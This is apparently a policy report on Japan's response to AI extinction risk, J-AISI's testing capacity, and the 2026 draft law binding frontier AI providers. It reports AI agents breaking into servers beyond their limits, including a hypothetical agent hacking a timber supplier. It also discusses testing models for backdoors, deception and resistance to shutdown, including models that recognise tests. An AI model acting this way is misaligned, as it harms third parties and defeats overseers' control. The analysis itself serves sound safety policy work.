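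| Jiji Press, 2026 | People in Japan | Will more advanced AI replace your friends and family? | Yes 24.9%, no 65.1% |

The Cabinet Office cited the KPMG figures in its summary of the AI bill to show that the public was anxious. The Sasakawa article, which draws on the 2024 Ipsos figures, calls Japanese opinion "strikingly pessimistic" and closer to opinion in several Western countries than in the rest of Asia. The Japanese sample reflected the make-up of the national population, so its composition probably doesn't explain the result.

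The simple version of the robot explanation fails because Japanese people were more worried than most, while their government was less willing than some others to discuss the worst outcomes. In a newer Ipsos survey, Japanese respondents had more expectations than anxiety, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). That result fits the theory better, but the source is a press release, and the apparent change may come from differently worded questions. Even if the change is real, a love of robots that goes back to the 1950s can't explain a reversal in opinion within two years. Growing use of AI is a likelier cause, because the Sasakawa article attributes the earlier pessimism partly to unfamiliarity.

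Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) gives figures by age that are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Around three in ten people in every age group from 18 to 59 expected AI to replace friends and family, so the average of 24.9% implies that older people, including the generation that read *Astro Boy* when it was new, were much more doubtful.

The cultural explanation is more believable in a weaker form, in which culture may affect which remedy seems natural to people who are already worried. In Japan that remedy may be living together with AI, as in Hiroshi Yamakawa's campaign, whereas a British or American campaigner would ask for a ban. This would explain the form of Japanese long-term thinking, but not the lack of attention from ministers.

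None of the questions in the table mentions extinction. The Sasakawa article lists concerns about privacy, unreliable answers, copyright, jobs and harm to students' thinking, so Japanese pessimism could be entirely about harms people have already seen. *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, a public survey by Tetsushi Tanibe (2026) of Waseda University, found that people who picture AI as making decisions by following rules were more concerned about unexpected risks, perhaps because they worry about how such a machine would act in a situation no rule covers. This concern is a little closer to the extinction argument, but it is still very different from fear of a machine with its own aims.

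### Campaigners, funders and translations

Ideas like extinction risk usually reach governments through advocates, and Japan has few people whose job is to promote them. Koichi Takahashi's alignment network dates only from 2024, and an American-based fund paid for the main early conference in Tokyo.

A shortage of Japanese texts on extinction risk was once part of the reason, but it explains little today. Akahata reported Coxon's resignation on 11 September, three days after he announced it. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review published *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？ 米国版編集部が読者の質問に答えた* (2026), a translated article in which its American editors answered subscribers' questions about whether AI could destroy humanity. Officials can translate other texts in a web browser.

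Japan still lacks people who turn an article into a parliamentary question, a draft bill or a meeting with a minister, though the Communist Party did some of this in the autumn of 2026. The party's involvement may not help win support from the governing party, since conservative politicians can easily dismiss a call to pause frontier AI when the same document calls for the Self-Defense Forces to stop using AI.

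It is hard to establish how much the lack of funding limited the influence of extinction arguments in Japan, because funders may have put little money there in the belief that Japanese politicians wouldn't listen.

### Who sits on the panels

Of the twelve members who attended the expert panel on 26 June 2026, six worked for companies, five were academics and one practised law. Their remarks about risk covered legal liability, information warfare, dependence on foreign models and too much trust in machines' judgement. A group with more AI safety researchers would presumably have raised other risks.

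The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) shows that the earlier study group had a wider membership, including industry associations, lawyers and a body for consumer advisers. That group also put loss of control in its table. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired both bodies, knew the argument too. So the advisers' backgrounds don't explain why the cabinet left it out.

The public did not force extinction risk back onto the agenda either. The government received about 9,000 comments on the draft of the second plan in five days in June. The minister, Kimi Onoda, said they were mainly about how to achieve trustworthy AI, and panel member Arisa Ema highlighted concerns about human rights and the environment. These accounts are weak evidence of what people wanted, partly because the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka suspected that bots had written many of the comments. Still, a better-balanced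 panel would probably have changed the recorded discussion more than the plan itself.

### Waiting for harm

Japanese lawmakers tend to regulate after they have seen damage, which is impossible with extinction. This explanation fits the AI Promotion Act well, and it also fits how the severe risks entered policy. Ministers acted on AI-aided hacking once Anthropic had a model that could do it. Takaichi spoke of loss of control after OpenAI agents, operating outside human supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

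Extinction arguments may have had little effect partly because their proponents ask officials to act on probabilities that officials can't check, such as a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages were "absolutely unscientific", although he still wanted governments to regulate. An official who hears that an agent ignored its limits last summer, and that a Japanese power company is about to install a similar one, has something specific to investigate, though both arguments can lead to the same precautions.

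Japan's habit of waiting for harm before it legislates is probably not a fixed legal tradition, because the ruling party itself wants to drop it. The party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* rejects legislating only after accidents and proposes to replace the argument over how strict regulation should be with "the design of trust" (信頼の設計). Japan passed its 2025 cyber defence law to prevent future attacks, but the law is only a partial exception to the habit, because the harm was already familiar and attackers had hacked Japanese companies long before 2025.

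### The American alliance

According to Akahata, Trump has called the idea that AI will rule the world and destroy humanity a hoax. AFP describes his government as firmly against global regulation that could stifle innovation. Japan depends on the United States for its defence and for access to frontier models, and a Japanese prime minister who campaigned for a pause in AI development would risk both.

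Yet Takaichi has departed from Washington's language. She declined to use Trump's word "superintelligence" and then used "loss of control", which he had not asked for. A few weeks earlier, Japan had also seemed willing to join a G7 statement on advanced AI without the Americans. The alliance brings Tokyo both the extinction argument and the objections to it, since the most prominent people making the argument work in California.

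Japan's alliance with the United States probably matters most when ministers consider remedies. They can speak about the danger with little diplomatic risk, but asking an ally to stop training its best models would carry a great deal. That would help explain why the Communist Party, which opposes the alliance, was free to ask for a pause.

### The same argument in the United Kingdom

Britain is a useful comparison because it is also an American ally with a parliamentary system, slow economic growth and a government that wants more AI. In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech a few days before the Bletchley summit. Kishida used the summit to promote the Hiroshima code.

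The gap had narrowed by September 2026 but was still visible. On the day after Coxon resigned, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from Britain's safety institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD asking for a treaty on superintelligence. Burnham had already given his AI safety minister a seat at the cabinet table. Nine months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had taken evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that people can't control superintelligence.

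Burnham's own reply was much like Takaichi's. He said AI posed risks to national security and could also make the country safer, but he didn't say it could kill everyone. The two countries therefore differ mainly below the level of prime minister in 2026, among opposition leaders, former ministers and committees.

| Explanation | Does it also apply in Britain? | Does it separate the two countries? |
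|---|---|---|
| Need for automation | Partly; ministers want growth, but the worker shortage is milder | Somewhat |
| No frontier laboratory | No; Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London | Yes |
| Friendly robots | No, but the public is worried in both countries | Not on survey evidence |
| Few campaigners and funders | No; Oxford had a research institute on existential risk from 2005 and Cambridge has had one since 2012 | Yes |
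| Panels of industry, law and applied AI | Partly; committees also hear from outsiders | Somewhat |
| Waiting for observed harm | Largely; in 2023 ministers left AI to existing regulators | Little |
| American alliance | Yes | Little |

Public worry doesn't distinguish the countries either. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings, and Japanese respondents were anxious well before that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes growing nervousness about AI across more than thirty countries. In a worried country, the effect of extinction arguments seems to depend on whether anyone organises the people who are worried.

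Language may explain part of the British head start. Coxon wrote in English, so a British member of parliament could read his post that evening. The Japanese Communists made their demand more than three weeks after the post. But some of that delay may reflect the parliamentary calendar, because party representatives in Japan question the prime minister near the start of a session, and in 2026 they did so on 8 October.

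### Which explanations survive

The shortage of campaigners, researchers and funders is the strongest explanation. Britain does not have this shortage, and it fits what happened to the study group's entry on loss of control, which had nobody to defend it afterwards. Unlike the lack of a frontier developer, it is also consistent with the cases of Finland and Norway. The lack of a developer is the next strongest explanation, mainly because it leaves Japan without insiders of its own and helps to explain why the country has so few researchers. Because the two are linked, one comparison can't separate their effects.

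Japan's need for automation and its alliance with the United States explain why even a government that took extinction seriously would hesitate to ask for a pause. The habit of waiting for harm before acting explains why the government responded to concerns about hacking but not extinction, although Britain shares much of that habit. The make-up of the panels looks more like a symptom than a cause. The Japanese view of robots as friendly does not explain official silence about extinction.

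Two counts could settle some of the remaining doubt with little work. The Japanese parliament publishes searchable minutes, so a researcher could count how often members linked AI with extinction (人類滅亡 or 人類絶滅) before and after September 2026, and record their parties. Counting the Japanese names on the 2023 statement and later open letters, and comparing the total with the number of AI researchers in each country, would show whether Japanese scientists are unusually sceptical or only less organised than scientists elsewhere. If many signed without affecting policy, the obstacle is political, whereas if hardly any signed, it begins in the universities.

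A survey should also put the same question about extinction to people in Japan and Britain in the same month. Before answering, half of each sample could read an estimated probability of extinction, and the other half a description of a real incident with an AI agent. If the incident moved Japanese respondents much more than the probability did, and British respondents reacted equally to both, the preference for observed harm would deserve a higher place among the explanations.

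OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Tokyo, so a public resignation there could help show whether extinction arguments have had little effect because Japan lacks insiders who warn of the risk or because it lacks campaigners. If a Japanese employee of either company resigned with a warning like Coxon's and ministers began to talk about extinction, that would favour the lack of insiders as the explanation. If newspapers covered the warning heavily for a week but no one in the governing party took it up, the lack of campaigners would look more important.

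## Whether Japan can test frontier models itself

Japanese officials can't check an insider's warning about the next frontier model unless someone Japan trusts has tested the model. Politicians who fear AI-aided hacking need to know what systems a model can break into, and researchers who fear loss of control need to know whether it stops when ordered to. In Japan, J-AISI would be responsible for this testing.

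In the spring of 2026, J-AISI could not test frontier models itself. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) presented *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) to officials from other ministries. The document concluded that J-AISI lacked the people and resources to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate AI itself, and so had produced only guides for companies.

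### An institute inside another agency

Kishida ordered the creation of J-AISI in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and it opened in February 2024. It is based on that order and has no statute of its own. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part, and the Cabinet Office leads the council that sets government policy for the institute.

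The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for managing information in its annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It admits that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, also holds a senior post at the insurance group Sompo, according to the institute's July overview (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

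This arrangement works for producing guides, which are public anyway. It is much less suitable for handling an unreleased model, because the developer would want to know exactly who could see the model and the test results.

### About 30 people and a target of 200

J-AISI had roughly 30 people when Takaichi told ministers on 19 December 2025 to aim for a staff of 200, on a par with Britain, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The latest official count, from March 2026, was still about 30, including part-timers. The Cabinet Office's figure of 31 includes people who also have jobs at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. According to J-AISI, the American centre and the EU's AI Office had about 60 people each.

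J-AISI's July overview contains no headcount, so it doesn't show whether ministers have kept the first AI Basic Plan's promise to double the staff.

Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, J-AISI would have 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The 2028 figure is half the number Takaichi asked for, and the roadmap has no date for reaching the full number.

Officials also asked ministries to lend J-AISI 13 people for one or two years each. Five would work on data quality, certification and guidelines for sectors such as healthcare and finance; three on running the organisation; three on AI security and national security; one on relations with foreign institutes; and one on a survey of how people use AI. Of these posts, only the three in security come close to testing frontier models, and the people who fill them may leave soon after learning the job. J-AISI is recruiting researchers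 separately.

J-AISI's funding has grown faster than its staff. It received 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 one. Britain's AI Security Institute costs about £66 million a year, according to the Mint opinion article *AI oversight*. That is about 13 billion yen at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used, so the fiscal 2025 money would cover roughly eight months of the British budget. Part of that money is for research on robots that work alongside people, and none of it is guaranteed to recur. The Cabinet Office wants to share formal responsibility for J-AISI and provide steady funding, but sharing responsibility would require a change in the law.

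In January 2026, the economy ministry (経済産業省) blamed J-AISI's shortcomings on weak staffing and budgets in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*. Pay is a large part of the problem, because civil service rules limit what J-AISI can offer when AI specialists are scarce everywhere. The ministry and IPA were adjusting their pay rules early in the year so that J-AISI could offer high and flexible salaries, according to 内閣府's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. Higher pay may not be enough, since Mint reports that many staff at Britain's institute took a pay cut to join. Japan also has to offer work that specialists want to do, and testing unreleased models would attract more of them than revising guides.

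### Guides, tools and benchmarks

J-AISI's two main guides are for companies that build or provide AI systems. The guide to evaluation perspectives lists what to check, and since March 2025 it has covered systems that handle images or sound as well as text. Staff tried the method in the red teaming guide on a prototype AI system and added the detailed procedures to the guide.

In September 2025 J-AISI released a free tool and test data based on the guides, along with the source code, so that companies could adapt them. About ten companies have since advised on improvements. J-AISI has also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, a framework for responding to incidents, and guidebooks on data quality and on appointing a chief AI officer.

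Other organisations did some of the technical work. The National Institute of Informatics made data for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, which J-AISI then supplied to other countries under its own name. NEC and others worked under contract on a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful information. The Cabinet Office complained that J-AISI uses the national laboratories' results but does not direct their work, though a small body has good reason to borrow expertise.

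In May 2026, Murakami presented a newer project to build Japanese benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI (村上 (2026), in *JAI-Trust*). Developers can train a model on the questions in a fixed benchmark. One of J-AISI's partners, the communications research institute NICT, is working on this weakness with a system that automatically writes risky prompts, sends them to a model and judges the answers. A second component compares a model's statements with a large collection of web pages to find possible falsehoods and bias.

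In October, NICT, Sakura Internet and the AI company Preferred Networks announced plans to put the system into practical use, according to マイナビニュース's *さくらインターネット、PFN、NICTが生成AIの「能動的評価基盤」社会実装へ、変化するリスクを継続評価* (2026). Sakura aims to start running it in the next fiscal year and may try it on both Japanese and foreign models. It tests for hate speech, misinformation, help with crime, and answers that don't fit Japanese law or culture, which British and American testers have little reason to check.

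### Joint tests with other institutes

J-AISI belongs to a network of ten government bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, and Japan has led its work on joint testing, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府). The network published reports on its second and third joint exercises in July 2025.

The second exercise evaluated models in different languages. This matters to Japan because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Japanese. The third exercise covered AI agents. The institutes used the exercises mainly to compare and improve their testing methods, not to certify models as safe. J-AISI's annual report links to the detailed reports but does not name the models or give their scores, so a minister who relied on it would not learn whether any model had failed.

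Japan and South Korea began a smaller collaboration on 8 and 9 October 2026, when about 30 people attended the first joint technical workshop of their AI safety institutes. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on red teaming them with more than one kind of input. South Korea has the same difficulty as Japan in getting early access to American models, so the two could usefully share methods, but neither can give the other that access.

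### Misuse, reliability and loss of control

J-AISI's published work mostly concerns reliability, harmful outputs and attacks on AI systems. The institute's definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security, transparency and the reduction of physical, psychological and economic harm. A system that evades shutdown could cause any of those harms, but the definition would not lead a tester to check for shutdown evasion.

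The Cabinet Office found that J-AISI does not analyse whether an AI system malfunctions deliberately, steers users' opinions or contains a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger behaviour the user doesn't expect. Officials listed these as matters of national security and cybersecurity, so they were probably thinking of a hostile developer who plants the behaviour. A model that learned to deceive its testers without anyone planning it would be a different problem, but some of the testing methods would overlap, because in both cases testers look for a model that behaves well until something changes.

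Officials plan to close part of the gap. They want J-AISI to test whether people could misuse frontier models, and the roadmap covers misuse for chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. J-AISI is also to write safety guidelines for AI agents, build a tool for checking them, and collect reports of incidents in areas such as power grids. The roadmap includes a marker for the arrival of AGI but no test for deception or resistance to shutdown.

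Such a test could be simple. J-AISI could give an agent a long task on an isolated copy of the power company's network and order it to stop halfway through. Testers would record whether it stopped, whether it tried to change the control that stops it, and whether it described its actions truthfully afterwards. They would then repeat the test with fewer signs that it was a test, in case the model had recognised it. A bad result would be a good reason to keep the agent off the live system, though a clean result would not prove it safe.

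Misuse tests provide some evidence about loss of control. An agent that can't break into a protected server is unlikely to escape to one. A cyber evaluation therefore helps show what a disobedient model could do, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would disobey.

### What a test of a foreign model requires

The agreements of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation show what outside testers need. According to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, they include privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers can try to break a model's safeguards. Without that waiver, a tester who asked a model for nerve agent instructions might break the developer's rules and lose their account.

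J-AISI's closest equivalent is a memorandum of cooperation it signed with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. They agreed to share information and good practice on evaluation, develop tools and benchmarks for assessing model capabilities, and exchange views on AI trends. The Cabinet Office's summary of the main terms does not mention access to unreleased models. It does envisage J-AISI testing new products from companies that have signed memoranda, so officials seem to regard the agreement as a first step.

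| Requirement | Use | Japan's position |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Finding a danger while the developer can still delay or change the model | No such promise among the main terms of the Anthropic memorandum |
| Permission to attack the model | Trying to break its safeguards without breaching the terms of service | Not among those terms either |
| Computing power and an isolated test environment | Running many long tests without risk to real systems | In the 8.8 billion yen budget; the roadmap has building first, testing later |
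| Specialists | Designing tests and judging answers about weapons or hacking | Few; the roadmap has 60 staff of all kinds in fiscal 2026 |
| Security clearance | Handling secret information about threats | Officials plan to use Japan's existing clearance system |

The government's access to Mythos, obtained for cyber defence, doesn't fill the first row. A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its payment system learns something about the model's skill, but it doesn't test whether the model would help an attacker. It also gets the model after the developer has decided that release is safe enough.

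J-AISI needs no access agreement to test models that anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If J-AISI built its test environment now, it could practise on models not far behind the frontier, which criminals can also use without being monitored.

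### Building an institute or relying on allies

Takaichi and the Liberal Democratic Party want a full testing institute. The party expects J-AISI to work with other public bodies and private companies at first and to develop its own technical capacity later. The Cabinet Office proposes something between the British institute, which tests models itself, and the institutes of Singapore, Canada and South Korea, which draw on research communities and open-source tools. Government and industry would write benchmarks together, and the government could run its own evaluations when making policy.

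Relying on allies would be cheaper and quicker. Britain already has more than 100 technical staff, and a Japanese team would take years to repeat their work. Japan already relies on British testing, since officials cited a British evaluation of Mythos in their May 2026 alert to infrastructure operators. A model's ability to write attack code is the same in Japan as in Britain, so there is little reason to pay for the same test twice.

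Japan may stop receiving the results. The American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the US government treated a finding as a commercial or diplomatic secret, Japan might never learn of it.

Britain publishes more, but it can test only the models that developers give it access to. In September 2026 its institute disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. Reports followed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing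 the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The British episode weakens both sides of the Japanese dispute. It shows that a supply of foreign results could easily stop, and that 200 people and the largest budget of any such institute don't guarantee access. Mint puts the American centre's budget at only $10 million a year, but the centre has privileged access because the developers are American companies. Japan's 8.8 billion yen is nearly six times that sum at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, but it won't buy the same access.

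Japan could get access to frontier models through the law, its market or an exchange. According to 春夏冬, the revision outlined in November 2026 would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report to the state. Officials would still need specialists to judge the reports. Takaichi offered that month to use J-AISI's expertise when working with other countries, and the offer will be more valuable to them if the institute can do tests that its partners can't, such as checking whether safeguards hold in Japanese.

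The best use of the next 30 recruits is probably narrower than either side suggests. A few could obtain clearance and work with the British institute on weapons and hacking tests, so that Japan understands results it can't reproduce. The rest could test open models and the agents that Japanese operators will soon install. To run the stop-order test on the power company's agent, J-AISI would need the company's cooperation and a copy of its network, but it wouldn't have to wait for a California laboratory to share an unreleased model.

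## Whether developers should be bound by law

Japanese officials cannot compel a laboratory to show J-AISI a model. A law could oblige developers to answer such requests, and people close to the government have drafted one twice in three years. The first draft, written for the ruling party in 2024, never became a bill. The second is the revision of the AI Promotion Act that the government outlined on 27 November 2026.

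### The 2024 proposal

In February 2024 four lawyers and a law professor wrote *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a draft for the Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024). The draft divided the AI business into developers, providers and users. Existing law already governed people's conduct, and sector laws covered particular industries, which left open whether developers of frontier models needed a law of their own.

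One proposed law would have covered large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The state would designate models above a certain size. Their developers would have to test them for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with the government, guard unreleased models against theft, and publish what the models could and couldn't do. Much of this repeated what American companies had promised the White House in 2023. Industry would help write the detailed standards, an approach called co-regulation, and the state would check compliance and could punish developers who broke the rules.

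The party soon became less enthusiastic about hard law, meaning rules with legal force. By April it wanted voluntary action first and only the "minimum necessary" (必要最小限) hard law, according to 自民党's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024). Industry did not publicly block the proposal. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies worldwide, supported the proposal's aims and welcomed the role it gave to private companies, though BSA's members might not have accepted fines.

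Part of the case for the proposal was that Europe, the United States and China were all moving to regulate frontier models by law. The American example was the weakest because it was an executive order, which, as the proposal noted, bound federal agencies and set no direct duties or penalties for private companies. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, too late to explain why the proposal failed, but the repeal removed one argument for reviving it.

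A month later the cabinet sent parliament the bill that became the AI Promotion Act. Jiji Press reported that the bill contained no penalties but would let the state publish the names of malicious companies. In December 2024, according to Jiji Press, the study group had wanted a law that would let the government ask companies in Japan and abroad for information. The act gave officials that right to ask.

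Three of the 2024 authors, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, returned to the question in October 2026 as members of the working group that drafted the revision.

### A month of drafting

On 26 October 2026, the Expert Panel on AI Strategy heard how the new working group would proceed. The group first met two days later, with Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo as chair. Besides the three people who wrote the 2024 draft, the other members were a computer scientist, the head of the AI company ABEJA, and Miho Naganuma, who represented the business federation Keidanren. No member came from a consumer or victims' group.

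The minutes of the group's first meeting do not name the speakers. One member said the state's power to gather information under Article 16 of the act worked in some cases and not in others, and that some disclosure might now need to be legally required. Another asked whether officials could use the article to demand a report when harm was feared but had not occurred. Others wanted the group to consider emergency orders, direct punishment, and models whose developers nobody can identify. There were also warnings against trying to address every AI risk through AI law, according to 春夏冬.

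On 11 November the secretariat presented a way to narrow the task. It sorted AI by performance (above or below a certain level) and risks by type (specific severe risks or all others), which gives four combinations. Only high-performance AI combined with a specific severe risk would need new hard law. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with the other three. The secretariat also gave providers priority over users, because criminal and sector law can already reach most users, while no sector law covers a company for providing a dangerous model.

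A week later the group considered a fuller draft by circulating papers instead of meeting. In passages of the draft that 春夏冬 quotes, officials wrote that regulating AI development and use as such was "not appropriate" (妥当ではない) and that Japan's basic policy of promoting AI did not need to change. They made an exception for "unknown risks" (未知のリスク) that existing law did not cover, and for fields where harm on an unprecedented scale was becoming a real prospect.

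The expert panel presented the outline of the bill on 27 November, thirty days after the working group first met. The earlier study group took five months to reach its interim report, even though it was recommending a law without penalties. In moving this quickly, the government has left the hardest choices for later, such as where to draw the line between high-performance AI and the rest.

The next steps after the outline are a public consultation and then a bill for the 2027 ordinary session of parliament, according to Infobae.

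### How the duties would work

The revision would put duties on companies that provide AI as a service, whereas the 2024 proposal would have put them on developers. The change makes no difference for ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers also provide the service, but it matters for a company that publishes a model for anyone to download and offers no service itself.

The table separates what officials wrote in the drafts, according to 春夏冬 and Infobae, from what newspapers have reported or officials have left open.

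| Part of the revision | In the drafts | Only reported, or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | High-performance services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk, including foreign services | No performance level or number of users; Jiji Press thinks ChatGPT and Claude are in view |
| Safety measures | Providers must take them, and must block answers that help with cyberattacks or CBRNE threats | Details left to guidelines; Seoul Economic Daily reports identity checks on users of models with strong hacking ability |
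| Incident reports | Providers must tell the state about serious harm or a concrete risk of it | Deadline undecided; officials cite 72 hours and 15 days in American state laws |
| Recommendation | The state asks a provider to correct inadequate measures | – |
| Order | The state orders the correction if the provider ignores the recommendation without a valid reason | – |
| Penalty | For defying an order or a request for reports; no sum | Up to 100 million yen (about $627,000), according to Nikkei |
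| Inspections | Officials will consider whether they need the power and, if so, how to limit it and protect trade secrets | Nikkei reports inspections of companies with weak safeguards |

The 100 million yen is therefore a newspaper's figure. Officials wrote only that the level should take other Japanese digital laws as a reference.

Under this design, a provider with poor safeguards breaks the law but isn't punished for that. Officials called the penalties "indirect" (間接的) and ruled out directly punishing what a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI. A provider that neglects its safeguards can wait for the recommendation and then the order, and comply at the last moment without paying anything. This suits companies that make honest mistakes, but it would be far too slow when a model is helping someone attack hospitals. The powers in the drafts do not include the emergency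 orders that a member raised in October.

The drafts also leave some doubt about whether a company could be penalized for hiding an incident. The November 18 draft includes penalties for breaching the duty to report, which could cover a provider that hides a break-in. According to Infobae, the later outline instead penalizes ignoring a request for reports. If the bill follows the outline, a company could keep quiet about an incident without risking a penalty until an official asked for a report, though Parliament could close this gap with one clause.

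Companies that build another firm's model into their own products would mostly be exempt. Officials thought the upstream provider should take the safety measures and were wary of putting the same duties on a firm that only uses the model. Officials may also exempt services whose design makes them low-risk, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

### Misuse only, or the system's own conduct too?

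Press accounts differ on which severe risks the duties cover. Jiji Press mentioned only measures to prevent cyberattacks, while Infobae also listed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. From either account, a reader would conclude that the revision covers people who misuse AI but not AI that goes wrong by itself.

Two other accounts cover both misuse and loss of control. SBS's *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진* (2026), a Korean broadcaster's summary of a Mainichi report, describes penalties for uncooperative companies when high-performance AI gets out of control or when people use it for cyberterrorism. According to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo report on the outline, providers would have to make their models refuse questions about attack methods or biological weapons, and to prevent out-of-bounds conduct, such as an AI system unexpectedly breaking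 into another company's servers.

The drafting papers support the second pair. In the 18 November draft, officials limited the new rules to cases in which AI is misused or behaves unexpectedly (予期しない動きをしたりして) and throws society into serious disorder. The Japanese phrase is from 春夏冬, who gives it without quotation marks, so the official wording may differ slightly. But the document that set up the working group also cites concern that high-performance AI might be misused or behave unexpectedly and put lives in serious danger. The shorter press accounts probably left out the reference to unexpected behavior.

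The duties cover harm from a system's own conduct, which is new. But loss of control, in the sense Takaichi seemed to mean, is narrower and more serious than unexpected behaviour. An agent that enters someone else's server and stops when an engineer tells it to has behaved unexpectedly, but nobody has lost control of it. To cover the more serious case, the guidelines would have to require providers to show that they can shut a model down and that it doesn't resist. Neither duty appears in any of these accounts. The guidelines could add both without a new vote in parliament, but they could also leave them out.

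### One break-in under two laws

Suppose a furniture maker in Nagoya subscribes to an AI agent from an American developer and asks it to find cheaper timber. A small supplier in Gifu doesn't publish its prices. Without being told to, the agent breaks into the supplier's server, copies the price list and damages the ordering system. The supplier loses a week of sales.

Under the 2025 act, officials can study the case because the supplier has suffered an infringement. Their authority to do so isn't certain, though, because Article 16 concerns AI that people develop or use for wrong purposes or by inappropriate methods, and asking for cheap timber is neither. An official would have to argue that the developer's weak safeguards were the inappropriate method. The official could then ask the developer for the agent's records. The developer has a duty to cooperate but faces no penalty for refusing.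 That leaves officials with guidance, advice and perhaps publicity.

Under the outline, the case would go differently:

1. The service would probably be covered, if its model counts as high-performance and enough people in Japan use it.
2. The developer would already have had a duty to stop its agents from breaking into other companies' servers.
3. It would have to report the incident if the harm was serious. One timber merchant's lost week might not qualify, but the same break-in at fifty suppliers probably would.
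4. Officials could demand the records, and a refusal would be punishable.
5. If the records showed poor safeguards, officials could recommend a correction, then order one, and finally seek a penalty.

The main gain is that the Japanese state would learn what happened and could get the agent fixed before it visited the next supplier. The supplier itself would get nothing, because the outline covers only the state and the developer.

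To be compensated, the supplier would have to work out whom to sue. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* describes the same uncertainty in simpler cases. For example, if an AI agent buys the wrong thing, current law doesn't make clear whether the user, the provider or the developer is responsible. A separate panel of twelve experts, also under Shishido, began work on this on 24 November and hopes to report as early as June 2027. Until it does, even a strict law on frontier models could leave victims unable to recover their losses.

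If the developer hadn't released the agent, and it broke into the Gifu server during a test in California, the damage would be identical. But the outline probably wouldn't apply, because the agent would have no users in Japan. Officials had a sensible reason to look at users, since a company needs to know in advance that it has duties under Japanese law. But the outline therefore gives more weight to having customers in Japan than to harming people there. A working group member noted in October that sector laws don't cover the stage at which developers build and experiment with models, and the outline doesn't cover it either.

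### The case for binding duties

The best argument for binding developers by law is that some companies have refused to cooperate under the 2025 act. The draft doesn't identify the companies or the investigations, so outsiders can't judge how serious the refusals were. Still, the refusals show that shame and publicity don't always work.

At the working group's November 11 hearing, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts alone "insufficient" (不十分) and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. According to 春夏冬, it suggested legally requiring them to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. The proposal is partly self-interested, since a company that already does this work loses little if its rivals have to do it too. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the company's support weakens the claim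 that binding law would frighten every developer away.

Binding duties would also protect careful companies from careless competitors. A provider that spends money on refusing dangerous requests may lose customers to one that doesn't. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, made a similar argument about foreign competition, saying that if Japanese rules missed services that foreign companies run from servers abroad, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan.

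### The case against

At the same hearing, Google advised against a "rigid approach" (硬直的なアプローチ) to frontier AI. It asked the government not to impose duties before release and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted any reporting to fit the existing system for cyber incidents, so that a company would not have to report one event to several ministries in different forms.

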